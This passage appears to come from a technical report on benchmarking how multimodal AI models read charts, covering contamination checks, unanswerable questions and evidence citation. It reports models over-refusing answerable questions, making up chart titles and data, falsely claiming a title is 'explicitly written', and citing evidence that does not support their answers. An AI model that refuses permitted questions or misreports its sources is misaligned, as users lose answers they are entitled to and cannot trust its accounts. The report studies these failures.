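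To find out whether this had inflated the score, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions by hand, changing either the question or the image so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest line might become one about the second-lowest. A model that had only memorized the original answers would do much worse on the new versions.

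Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions (85.1%) than on the originals (83.2%), according to *Section 6*, an outside summary of the system card. Anthropic reports that two competing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro, also did better on the rewritten set, and concludes that contamination is unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the Mythos Preview score.

This is good evidence against large-scale memorization. For comparison, an earlier test found a large effect in one model. Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from the older benchmarks FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA and wrote new questions about the same charts. The score of SPHINX V2, an open model trained on data from those benchmarks, fell from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions. The scores of the proprietary models they tested changed little.

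Anthropic's test is less able to detect a small effect. With 100 questions, a score near 84% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the test could easily miss memorization worth two or three points. All three models did better on the rewritten questions, possibly because those questions were slightly easier or because the new set has fewer faulty reference answers than the original. The test also does not rule out that a model remembers what a paper reported, rather than the answer to one question, and uses that knowledge on both versions. Such a model would still need to connect the remembered result to the new question.

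### Correct answers without the visual detail

Even a model that has memorized nothing may answer correctly without using the part of the image that the question is about. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing without Looking* on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their main benchmark, POPE, asks whether an object appears in a photograph, with yes or no as the answer.

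Lan and colleagues first deleted random pieces of the image after the vision encoder had processed it. Deleting 75% of the pieces lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. As they point out, this result alone is weak evidence, because the encoder mixes information between pieces and the remaining ones may still describe those deleted. They then altered the photographs directly.

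The seven models answered 94% to 98% of the POPE questions correctly with intact photographs, and 76% to 81% with 75% of each photograph blacked out. With no photograph, they answered 50% to 57% correctly, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no test. So the models did use the images, but they kept much of their accuracy when most of each image was hidden.

In a more targeted experiment, Lan and colleagues kept only the questions whose correct answer was yes and altered the object each question was about. They blacked out the object's exact shape in one version, blacked out the whole rectangle around it in another, and used an image model to replace it with something unrelated in a third. The table gives the percentage of questions to which each model still answered yes.

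| Model | Original | Shape blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

The results for the blacked-out shapes are easy to overinterpret because a black patch in the outline of a baseball glove still looks like a glove, and a person might reasonably answer yes. The replacement test is stronger because the object is gone and the right answer is always no. The models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, presumably because the rest of the scene suggested the missing object.

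A model can also become less confident without a change in its accuracy score. Lan and colleagues measured the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigned to "yes" and "no". When they removed the object, this difference shrank, but the answer often stayed the same.

These tests used photographs and fairly small models, so the percentages do not carry over to CharXiv or to the models that now lead on it. The answer to a yes-or-no question is easier to guess from the scene than the answer to a chart question is from its wording, as GPT-4o's score of 10.8% on CharXiv's reasoning questions without the charts indicates. But once a model can see the chart, the printed text may provide context of the same kind. Suppose the legend of a figure in a machine-learning paper lists five methods, one of them labelled "Ours", and the question asks which is the most accurate. Authors usually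 publish figures in which their own method wins, so a model could pick "Ours" from the legend without following the curves. That answer would be printed in the chart and would usually match the reference, in which case the judge would give it a 1.

Swapping two legend entries in the image would expose this shortcut, because the correct answer would become a different method. Some of Anthropic's rewritten CharXiv questions have altered images, but its published results combine these with questions where only the wording changed.

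## Questions the figure cannot answer

A prompt that requires answers from printed text must also allow a reply such as "Not Applicable" when nothing suitable is printed. But a model can also give that reply to questions the figure does answer.

| | Figure contains the answer | Figure doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Correct, misreading or binding error | Unsupported answer or binding error |
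| Model declines | Over-refusal | Correct |

A benchmark with only answerable questions never tests the right-hand column, and one with only unanswerable questions rewards a model that declines everything.

### CharXiv's "Not Applicable" questions

One of the four descriptive questions about each CharXiv chart is unanswerable, or 1,000 of the 4,000 in the validation set. Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea from earlier benchmarks such as SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions that can't be answered from its passages. They describe CharXiv as the first chart benchmark to include unanswerable questions.

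Eleven of the 19 templates allow the answer "Not Applicable". The chart may lack a title, an axis label, a legend or a color bar. It may be the wrong kind of chart for the question, such as a bar chart when the question asks for the number of lines. Or the question may have no single answer, as when it asks for the difference between neighboring ticks on an axis marked 1, 10, 100. In that case the figure is complete, and the model has to notice that the differences are unequal.

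Some of these replies are conventions that a model could not guess. A sensible reader might say that a bar chart contains 0 lines, but a worked example in CharXiv's grading prompt fails a reply of 0 because the reference answer is "Not Applicable". Other wordings of that answer can pass, such as "There is no title".

A model that replied "Not Applicable" to every descriptive question would score exactly 25%. GPT-4o scored 19.85% when it guessed without the charts, and two weak models that saw the charts, MoAI and Qwen VL Plus, scored about 29%. Models that behave very differently can therefore get similarly low descriptive scores.

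The 2024 models that got less than 80% of the unanswerable questions right differed in which types they got wrong. IDEFICS 2 Chatty, an open model with 8 billion parameters, failed nearly 90% of those about titles and axis labels but passed more than 90% of those about line intersections and legends. This may be because an untitled chart usually contains other text that could pass for a title, while a chart without lines contains nothing that looks like an intersection.

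That explanation does not fit every model. InternLM-XComposer2 (IXC2), another open model, handled about 80% of the unanswerable title and label questions correctly, but failed on tick differences when the ticks were words or unevenly spaced. The 80% may overstate its ability to tell when a title or label is missing. It answered only 16% of all y-axis label questions correctly, including the answerable ones, and it received each chart at 490 by 490 pixels. A model that can't read a label may answer that there is none, which counts as correct when the label is in fact missing.

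### A missing title and a shared label

Wang and colleagues print six models' replies to questions that most of the models got wrong. These cases were chosen because they are failures, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common the errors are.

In one case, GPT-4o gave "Powell Q&A" as the title of an untitled panel. The models were instructed to reply "Not Applicable" if there was no explicit title, but all six supplied one. MGM HD Yi 34B, an open model, gave the same answer as GPT-4o and added that this title "is explicitly written in the upper right corner of the subplot". A program that only searched the figure for those words would have accepted the answer. The model's claim is also weak evidence, since "explicitly written" is the prompt's own wording and the model could have repeated it without checking the figure.

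GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made the opposite mistake, over-refusal. They replied "Not Applicable" to the question about the shared date label, "BJD-2450000". Claude 3 Sonnet explained that no explicit label was "written for that particular subplot". That may be literally true, because the label was not next to the subplot, but the answer ignores the rule about shared labels.

Another figure comes with the same instructions and the same question, which asks for the x-axis label of the subplot at row 2 and column 1. That subplot has no x-axis label, but GPT-4o answered "U". It had declined to answer for the earlier figure, where the label exists, so neither a general tendency to answer too readily nor one to decline too readily can explain both replies.

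A model can also use the rule about shared labels, which is meant to prevent over-refusal, to justify a wrong answer. In a fourth case, a subplot has no y-axis label. GPT-4o correctly declined to give one, but MGM HD Yi 34B answered "Win Rate", with the explanation that the label was shared across all three subplots in the row.

### ChartHal's three kinds of unanswerable question

CharXiv's unanswerable questions come from a few templates about chart elements. ChartHal, by a different Wang and colleagues, covers more ways a question can fail to fit a chart. They sampled charts with one or two subplots from CharXiv and used OpenAI's o4-mini to write questions and reference answers. Human annotators then discarded unsuitable pairs and corrected the rest. Of the final 1,062 questions, 823 are unanswerable. The examples below use the chart with a North bar at 48 and a South bar at 31.

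| Type | Questions | Example | Reply that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 269 | How many goals did the home team score? | Points out the mismatch and does not answer |
| Inexistent | 344 | How tall is the East bar? | Says that the chart has no such data |
| Contradictory | 210 | South is taller than North. By how much? | Corrects the premise, then declines or answers from the chart |
| Normal | 239 | Which bar is taller? | Matches the reference answer |

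Each type includes descriptive, reasoning and open-ended questions. The models reply in their own words, and GPT-4o grades each reply 1 or 0. The rules are looser for open-ended questions, where the model may speculate about something the chart lacks as long as it makes its uncertainty clear. If an open-ended question contains a false premise, the model must recognize the contradiction but may then give a tentative answer.

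The next table gives the percentage of replies that passed, with the models at their default reasoning settings.

| Model | Irrelevant | Inexistent | Contradictory | Normal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65 | 70 | 19 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 53 | 50 | 59 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 31 | 17 | 68 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 37 | 7 | 54 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 16 | 9 | 80 | 27 |
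| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26 | 25 | 2 | 47 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 29 | 28 | 0 | 37 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 22 | 25 | 1 | 44 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 16 | 5 | 66 | 23 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 12 | 2 | 67 | 22 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 14 | 26 | 0 | 42 | 21 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 10 | 22 | 0 | 44 | 19 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 5 | 11 | 0 | 35 | 13 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 42 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

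GPT-5-mini has the best score on answerable questions and one of the worst on unanswerable ones. It passed about 12% across the three unanswerable types, compared with 55% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The overall ranking depends heavily on the mix of questions, and 77% of ChartHal's are unanswerable. With CharXiv's mix of three answerable questions to one unanswerable, GPT-5-mini would score about 63% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B about 52%, reversing their order.

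Setting GPT-5's reasoning effort to high raised its overall score only from 34.4% to 34.5%. It did slightly better on contradictory questions and slightly worse on irrelevant and inexistent ones.

A model can fail an unanswerable question without making up data. If it replies "17" to the contradictory question in the first table, it gives the correct difference between the bars but fails because it doesn't correct the premise. It also fails if it answers an irrelevant question correctly from general knowledge, because the rules require it not to answer. The inexistent questions are the clearest test of whether a model makes up chart data.

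Wang and colleagues also tried Woodpecker, a method that uses object detectors to help correct a model's answers. It raised the overall score of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 4% to 11%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much stronger model, the pass rate rose by about one percentage point on inexistent questions, which ask about data missing from the chart, but fell from 51% to 43% on normal questions, which the chart can answer.

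### Permission to decline

ChartHal's prompts contain only the chart and the question, with no line telling the model it may decline to answer. Wang and colleagues consider this closer to ordinary use, where people rarely tell a model that their question may have no answer. They ran two models on CharXiv's unanswerable questions with and without such a line to measure its effect.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
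|---|---|---|
| Instruction included | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Instruction left out | 1.4% | 18.0% |

The effect is very large, and it reverses the order of the two models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the instruction makes models too inclined to abstain. That may be right, especially for the smaller model, but their test could not detect over-refusal because it included only unanswerable questions. A model that began declining every question would show the same gain as one that learned to decline only the unanswerable ones.

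The scores without the instruction are also hard to interpret, because removing it takes away CharXiv's conventions as well as the permission to answer "Not Applicable". A model asked whether any lines intersect in a bar chart might reply "No". CharXiv's rules require "Not Applicable", but the model cannot know that without the instruction. If the same grading rules applied, models lost some points for reasonable replies.

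When a benchmark tells a model it may decline to answer, the score is weak evidence of what the model does without that permission. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that ask a model to judge whether a question is answerable, because they do not test whether the model would decline on its own when simply asked the question.

### Unanswerable questions about everyday charts

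The 2022 ChartQA benchmark filtered out questions that its charts could not answer, but its successor, *ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), includes them on purpose. It has 1,948 questions about 1,341 charts, dashboards and infographics from 157 websites. By ChartHal's count, 368 of the questions are unanswerable. People chose these to stay close to the chart's topic, so a model can't reject them just for being off topic. Every prompt includes an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the image lacks the information, even when the question is multiple choice or asks whether a claim is true.

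| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51% | 63% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 37% | 29% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 29% | 8% |
| TinyChart | 16% | 0.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first among these models on answerable questions but fourth on unanswerable ones. TinyChart, a small model trained specifically on charts, correctly declined one of the 368 unanswerable questions. InternVL2.5-8B correctly declined more than half of them but passed only 6% of ChartHal's inexistent questions. The two benchmarks use different charts and questions, but the gap fits the earlier finding that permission to decline matters a great deal.

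Masry and colleagues say that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash handle unanswerable questions relatively well, but their results don't show how often those models declined answerable ones. GPT-4o failed about 60% of the answerable questions, and some of those failures could be refusals rather than misreadings.

In *Chart-R1*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a related result for a 7-billion-parameter model they trained to reason about charts step by step. In a sample of 50 of its errors on ChartQAPro, unanswerable questions were among the three most error-prone types, along with visual reasoning and questions spanning several charts. They also say the model rejects most unanswerable questions, although its new training data contained none. Both statements can be true, because unanswerable questions can account for many of the errors even if the model handles most of them correctly. But Chen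 and colleagues give no rejection rate, and ChartQAPro's prompt allows the model to decline, so their claim that the model learned to reject these questions through training is weakly supported.

### What a total score hides

Benchmarks should report both how often a model answers unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones, as an invented example shows. Two models take a test with 100 unanswerable and 300 answerable questions, and each is right on 90% of the answerable questions it attempts. Model B declines much more often than model A.

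| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 60 | 95 |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 40 | 5 |
| Answerable questions declined | 6 | 60 |
| Answerable questions right | about 265 | 216 |
| Answerable questions wrong | about 29 | 24 |
| Total score | 81% | 78% |

Model A scores 3 points higher than model B, but it makes up 40 answers and B makes up only 5. When the models do answer, about 88% of B's answers are right, compared with 79% of A's.

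The winner depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. If that share is *u*, the scores are:

A = 0.882(1 − *u*) + 0.60*u*

B = 0.72(1 − *u*) + 0.95*u*

The two models score equally when *u* is about 0.32. Model A would therefore score higher with CharXiv's share of 25% or ChartQAPro's 19%, and model B would score much higher with ChartHal's 77%. No single mix suits every use, because the proportion of unanswerable questions depends on who is asking and why.

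A benchmark could instead subtract a penalty for each made-up answer. Model B scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 0.4 of the credit for a correct answer. A penalty that large could easily be justified for someone copying numbers into a medical report, but might not be for someone skimming a chart out of curiosity.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to the size of the penalty. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people responses to general text questions. The responses were a mixture of correct answers, hallucinated answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants rated the hallucinated answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were more satisfied with them than with refusals. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Training a model on such satisfaction ratings would push it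 towards model A.

Refusing too often is also a problem. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier test on text in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions. Chart benchmarks rarely report how often models wrongly refuse.

Recent work on other kinds of images does report results for both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on 2,079 multimodal questions, and none of the systems exceeded 65% on both types. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a stricter measure called dual accuracy, which pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable twin and gives credit only if the model answers the first correctly and declines the second. A model that answers everything or declines everything therefore gets no credit. If successes on the two questions were independent, model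 A would have a dual accuracy of about 53% (0.882 × 0.60) and model B about 68% (0.72 × 0.95).

Such pairs are useful only if no other cue reveals which one is unanswerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* describes a benchmark that made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A simple classifier could identify the unanswerable cases with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. CharXiv and ChartHal avoid that problem because they use unedited figures and ask both answerable and unanswerable questions about the same charts. ChartHal's wording may still reveal some unanswerable cases, because o4-mini was prompted to begin descriptive contradictory questions with a false statement about the chart.

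## Requiring the model to show its evidence

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so some benchmarks also require the model to identify the evidence region, the part of the image that supports the answer.

A model can indicate the region that supports its answer in three ways, and the choice has a large effect on the scores. It can write coordinates, usually four numbers that fix the edges of a box. It can choose among elements that a program has already found and numbered, so that "1" might stand for the bar labeled North. Or it can quote words from the image, and a program then finds where they are printed.

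Most of this research uses documents (PDF or web pages that are mostly text). Only a few studies use charts, where the evidence is often a shape.

### Scoring a box

A model's box almost never coincides exactly with the reference box, so benchmarks score how much the two overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover together

Suppose the North bar is 40 pixels wide and 240 high, the South bar is 40 wide and 155 high, and the whole chart is 300 by 300 pixels. The reference region is the North bar.

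| Model's box | Shared area | Total area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North bar exactly | 9,600 | 9,600 | 1.00 |
| Same size, 10 pixels to the right | 7,200 | 12,000 | 0.60 |
| Same size, 20 pixels to the right | 4,800 | 14,400 | 0.33 |
| The whole chart | 9,600 | 90,000 | 0.11 |
| The South bar | 0 | 15,800 | 0.00 |

A common rule accepts a box if the IoU is at least 0.5, which only the first two boxes reach. The box around the whole chart fails even though it contains the evidence. If it passed, a model could get full marks by boxing everything. Small shifts lower the IoU sharply for thin shapes. If the North bar were only 10 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 10 pixels would reduce the IoU to zero.

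Many answers depend on several regions. Recall is the share of reference regions that the model's boxes match, and precision is the share of the model's boxes that match a reference region. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low.

### Correct answers with the wrong evidence

Strict accuracy counts an answer as correct only if its evidence is also right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and cites the right region for 45 of those 80. Its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its strict accuracy is 45%. The other 35 correct answers are attribution hallucinations, meaning that the cited evidence does not support them. The attribution hallucination rate is 35 out of 80, or about 44%.

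In an attribution hallucination, the model gives the right answer but does not correctly report where the answer appears. The model may have guessed the answer or remembered it from training, or it may have read the answer in the right place and then failed to report that place. Strict accuracy scores these cases the same, and the main document studies disagree about how much the last one matters.

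### Coordinates in long documents

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. For each piece of evidence, the model must give a page number and a box around a complete paragraph, table, figure or note. Only 7% of the crucial evidence regions are images, so the results are mostly about text and tables.

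An automated process wrote the questions and selected the reference evidence. It hid regions one at a time and counted a region as crucial if a strong model could no longer answer without it.

An answer earns strict credit if a judge model scores it at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence passes one of two tests. Either the tested model's boxes match at least 60% of the crucial regions, or the judge scores the cited parts of the page at least 4 out of 5 for how well they support the answer. Ma and colleagues tested 20 models, six of which appear below.

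| Model | Answer score | Right page | Right region | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

The two middle columns give page and region recall. The answer score is an average mark, not the share of correct answers, so subtracting strict accuracy from it does not give the attribution hallucination rate. Even so, Qwen3.6-Plus has about the same answer score as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but less than a quarter of its strict accuracy.

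GPT-5.4's strict accuracy is nearly twice its recall for regions, so some of its passes, and probably many, depend on the judge's opinion of the evidence. On 200 samples, the judge's average marks were within 0.16 points of those from human experts, but the judge and the experts could still have disagreed on individual answers.

In one example, GPT-5.4 had to find the hourly rates for a contract's optional renewal years. It gave all the rates correctly, including $170 for a technical lead in the first year, but cited a different pricing table, in which the corresponding rate was $145. This resembles a binding error, except that the mistake is in the citation rather than the answer.

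Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether models were failing only because they drew boxes badly. They sorted every answer that failed the strict test into four groups. Imprecise boxes, which found a crucial region but fitted it poorly, made up only 1% to 5% of failures, depending on the model. Citations of the wrong page or element made up 35% to 52%, and wrong answers made up the rest. They conclude that models do cite the wrong evidence.

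The breakdown shows only where each box landed, which may not be where the model found the answer. A model that read the right paragraph but wrote bad coordinates could put its box in a blank margin, which would count as citing the wrong element. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered perfectly, but its boxes contained blank space or only part of the evidence. The wrong-page group also includes answers with no box.

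Image resolution also affects scores. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page, Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its strict accuracy from 22.5% to 11.8%. The open models received smaller page images than some of the proprietary ones, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

### Quotations in place of coordinates

*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, July 2026) tested whether the coordinates themselves were the problem. It ran six open models twice on 719 CiteVQA questions, each about a single document. In one run, the models wrote coordinates under CiteVQA's original prompt, and in the other they copied the supporting text word for word.

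Two more programs converted each quotation into a region of the page. A layout parser divided every page into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and captions. A retrieval model then compared each quotation with images of all the blocks in the document. It matched each quotation to a different block, choosing the set of matches with the highest total similarity. The box around the matched block became the citation.

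| Model | Evidence recall: coordinates → quotations | Attribution hallucination: coordinates → quotations | Answer score: coordinates → quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 → 39.9 | 97.0 → 41.2 | 59.6 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.3 → 34.9 | 92.1 → 47.0 | 61.9 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 → 25.9 | 87.3 → 65.4 | 89.7 → 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 → 46.9 | 82.1 → 40.5 | 91.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 → 29.9 | 95.9 → 48.0 | 39.5 → 37.2 |
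| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 → 44.5 | 87.1 → 38.6 | 78.7 → 77.0 |

Evidence recall rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%, and the attribution hallucination rate roughly halved for most models. Answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 6 points, mainly on questions that needed a calculation. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the prompts, because the coordinate prompt contained a worked calculation that led the model to write out its arithmetic.

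Much of the failure in these open models therefore seems to come from having to express a location as numbers. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B produced a usable box in only 33% of its replies to the coordinate prompt. In most of the others, it answered the question and described the location by page number, section title or table name. CiteVQA scores such a reply as having no evidence.

Liu and colleagues also moved each coordinate box to the block it overlapped most on the page the model had named, but recall still reached only 5% to 24%. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' conclusion that most of the boxes were not near misses. The two papers differ on what a complete miss means.

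Some of the improvement came from the retrieval model rather than the quotations. When Liu and colleagues searched with the question alone and kept the number of citations the same, recall of the evidence was between 23% and 29%. Quotations from Gemma-3-12B added almost nothing, raising recall from 29.1% to 29.9%. Quotations from Qwen3.5-9B added about 3 points, and those from the other four models added between 7 and 19.

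Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview can cite evidence by coordinates, reaching 69% recall on CiteVQA's single-document questions. Even with quotations, at least 39% of each model's correct answers lacked adequate evidence.

### What a quotation can prove about a chart

The quotation study is encouraging for requirements based on printed text, because models that can't write usable coordinates can still copy words, and a program can look those words up. But several of the study's details, and the nature of charts, limit what can be concluded from a quotation.

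The models often didn't copy exactly, although they were told to quote verbatim. Only 15% to 40% of their quotations matched the parsed text of a block word for word. That range somewhat understates how often they copied exactly, because a quotation that ran across two blocks failed the test.

The retrieval step can also hide an invented quotation, because it matches every quotation to some block and gives no warning when the text is made up. Searching for the exact words would expose the invention, but it would also reject faithful paraphrases. Liu and colleagues suggest dropping citations with low similarity scores. Keeping only the fifth with the highest scores raised Qwen3.5-27B's citation precision from 31% to 44%, so more than half of the remaining citations still missed the crucial evidence.

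Quoting text from a chart may add nothing to the answer. If a model says that North is the taller bar and quotes "North" as its evidence, it only repeats its answer. The evidence is the heights of the two bars, which no words in the chart state. A quoted tick label can also be ambiguous, because a figure with six panels may have "10" printed on six axes.

The results for different kinds of evidence show the same limit. With quotations, Qwen3.5-27B's recall rose from 6% to 44% for text but only from 11% to 13% for figures. It found nine of the 71 figure regions instead of eight. Gemma-4-31B went from nine to 14, and Qwen3-VL-8B from none to seven. The prompt told models to quote a figure's caption or notes, so they could not cite a figure that had neither.

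One question asked for the marker colors and shapes of two series in a chart. Qwen3-VL-8B described the chart when it should have quoted something, and the retrieval model matched this description to a heading on the previous page. Liu and colleagues found the chart when they replaced the description with the question and Qwen3-VL-8B's answer as the search query.

In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,523 evidence regions from scientific documents by how each one supported its answer. About 77% stated the information directly, 3% needed condensing, and 20% supported the answer only through a comparison, a calculation or other reasoning. Fewer than a third of the questions involved a figure or table, so the share that needs reasoning would probably be higher in a set made up only of charts.

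### Evidence after the answer

A model that has to answer and cite at once may do worse at both. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks. A model may have to answer and draw a box around the evidence, box the evidence without answering, or box it after being given the correct answer. The benchmark has about 296,000 questions, 10,535 of them for testing, on single document pages that include scans, slides and web pages.

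De Grandis and colleagues hid each element of a page in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability a multimodal model gave to the correct answer. They used the element with the largest effect as the reference region. They discarded questions where no element had a clear effect or where two had similar effects. This makes the reference regions more reliable, but it removes questions whose evidence is spread over several places.

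The table shows box F1 scores, averaged over the seven test sets, for four of the 16 models.

| Model | Answer and box together | Box only | Box after the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 14.0 | 17.6 | 19.1 |

Qwen3-VL-32B was the best model without special training in showing evidence. When it had to answer each question and draw a box around the evidence, it answered about 64% of the questions correctly and got both the answer and the box right on 25%. Roughly six in ten of its correct answers therefore came with the wrong box. Doing both tasks at once is somewhat harder, but most of the difficulty remains when the model only has to locate the evidence. In that setting, giving it the correct answer raised its score by less than 3 points.

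Evidence that a model finds after answering can help a reader check the answer, but it does not show how the model reached that answer. For example, a model could guess "North", then find the taller bar and correctly draw a box around it.

These results are also mainly about text. Pictures make up about 11% of the test regions, and that category includes photographs and diagrams as well as charts. Both DocAttriBench and CiteVQA treat a figure as one element, so a box around the whole two-bar chart would count as the right evidence whether the model had used the North bar or the South bar. A high score on documents therefore wouldn't show whether the model can point to the right part of a chart.

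### Pointing inside a chart

The system in *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) receives a chart with a question and its answer, and has to identify the bars, pie slices or points on a line that support the answer. Image-processing programs outline the bars and slices and divide each line into short segments. They then print a label on each element, and GPT-4o chooses among the labels. For comparison, Suri and colleagues also had GPT-4o write coordinates for the same charts.

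| Charts | GPT-4o writing coordinates, F1 | ChartLens, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar charts made from airline filings | 22.8 | 69.3 |
| Bar charts from PlotQA | 3.3 | 34.7 |
| Bar charts from ChartQA | 7.8 | 64.1 |
| Pie charts from ChartQA | 7.2 | 48.6 |

As in the quotation study, the same model did far better when it didn't have to write numbers. However, two features of the test favour ChartLens. A box had to reach an IoU of 0.9 to count, so a slightly misplaced one failed, whereas ChartLens uses outlines drawn by a program. GPT-4o also drafted the reference evidence for the PlotQA and ChartQA charts from the underlying data, and people then checked it. The reference may therefore favour the kind of evidence GPT-4o tends to select.

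Overlap scores do not suit line charts, where the evidence may be a single point. Suri and colleagues instead measured how often the cited area contained the right point and how much of the image it covered. On ChartQA's line charts, ChartLens included 78% of the points while covering about 5% of the image. Kosmos-2, an older model trained to draw boxes, included 87% but covered 41% of the image, and so large an area is less useful to a reader looking for the evidence.

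ChartLens can point to the taller bar, which a quotation cannot do, but it does not handle titles, labels or captions, so it cannot point to the printed word "North". A complete justification needs both the bar and the word.

*DRAGON* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026) gives a model a diagram, a question and the correct answer, and requires boxes around everything needed to verify the answer, including legends, axes and labels. On the part that uses ChartQA's charts, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 9.0, Kimi K2.5 11.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 6.5. These scores are far below those of ChartLens, but the task is harder and the models had to write the box coordinates.

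In a second approach, the models listed the evidence in words, then wrote a box for each item. F1 fell to 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.9 for Kimi K2.5, but rose to 9.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Describing the evidence in words is apparently not enough. In the quotation study, a separate program turned the words into regions, but here the model had to do that itself.

In charts, models can have trouble choosing the right evidence as well as giving its coordinates. *DIAGRAMS* (Iyengar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes a tool in which a model proposes evidence and a person corrects it. For ChartQA, the regions were already marked, so the model mostly had to choose among them. Reviewers kept 55% of the regions it proposed, and its proposals covered only 42% of the final evidence, compared with 91% on school science diagrams. Reviewers had to add 8,523 chart regions, of which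 8,308 were already marked but the model had not chosen them.

Part of the difficulty is that people don't fully agree on what evidence a chart answer needs. A reader who already knows which bar is North may need only the tops of the two bars, while another would also want the labels and the axis. Reviewers agreed 87% of the time on whether the evidence for 100 ChartQA questions covered every step of the reasoning.

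## Errors that remain when the answer is printed

A model can follow a grounding instruction exactly, replying with text printed in the figure, and still be wrong, because the instruction constrains only some of the steps in reading a chart.

### The steps of reading a chart

In this example, the chart with the North and South bars is the left panel of a figure whose right panel has two more bars, East at 40 and West at 22. The question is which bar in the left panel is taller. The table gives one possible mistake for each step in answering it.

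| Step | Mistake | Answer | Printed in the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the panel | Uses the right panel | East | Yes |
| Find the marks | Overlooks the North bar | South | Yes |
| Read the text | Misreads a letter | Worth | No |
| Attach the text to the mark | Gives the taller bar its neighbour's label | South | Yes |
| Compare or calculate | Judges the South bar to be taller | South | Yes |

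CharXiv's text-in-chart instruction excludes only "Worth".

Three of the mistakes also lead to the same answer, "South". That answer is a binding error whichever mistake produced it, because "binding error" describes the answer and not its cause. Finding the cause requires either the model's written working or a chart designed so that one step is much harder than the rest.

### What went wrong in CharXiv's examples

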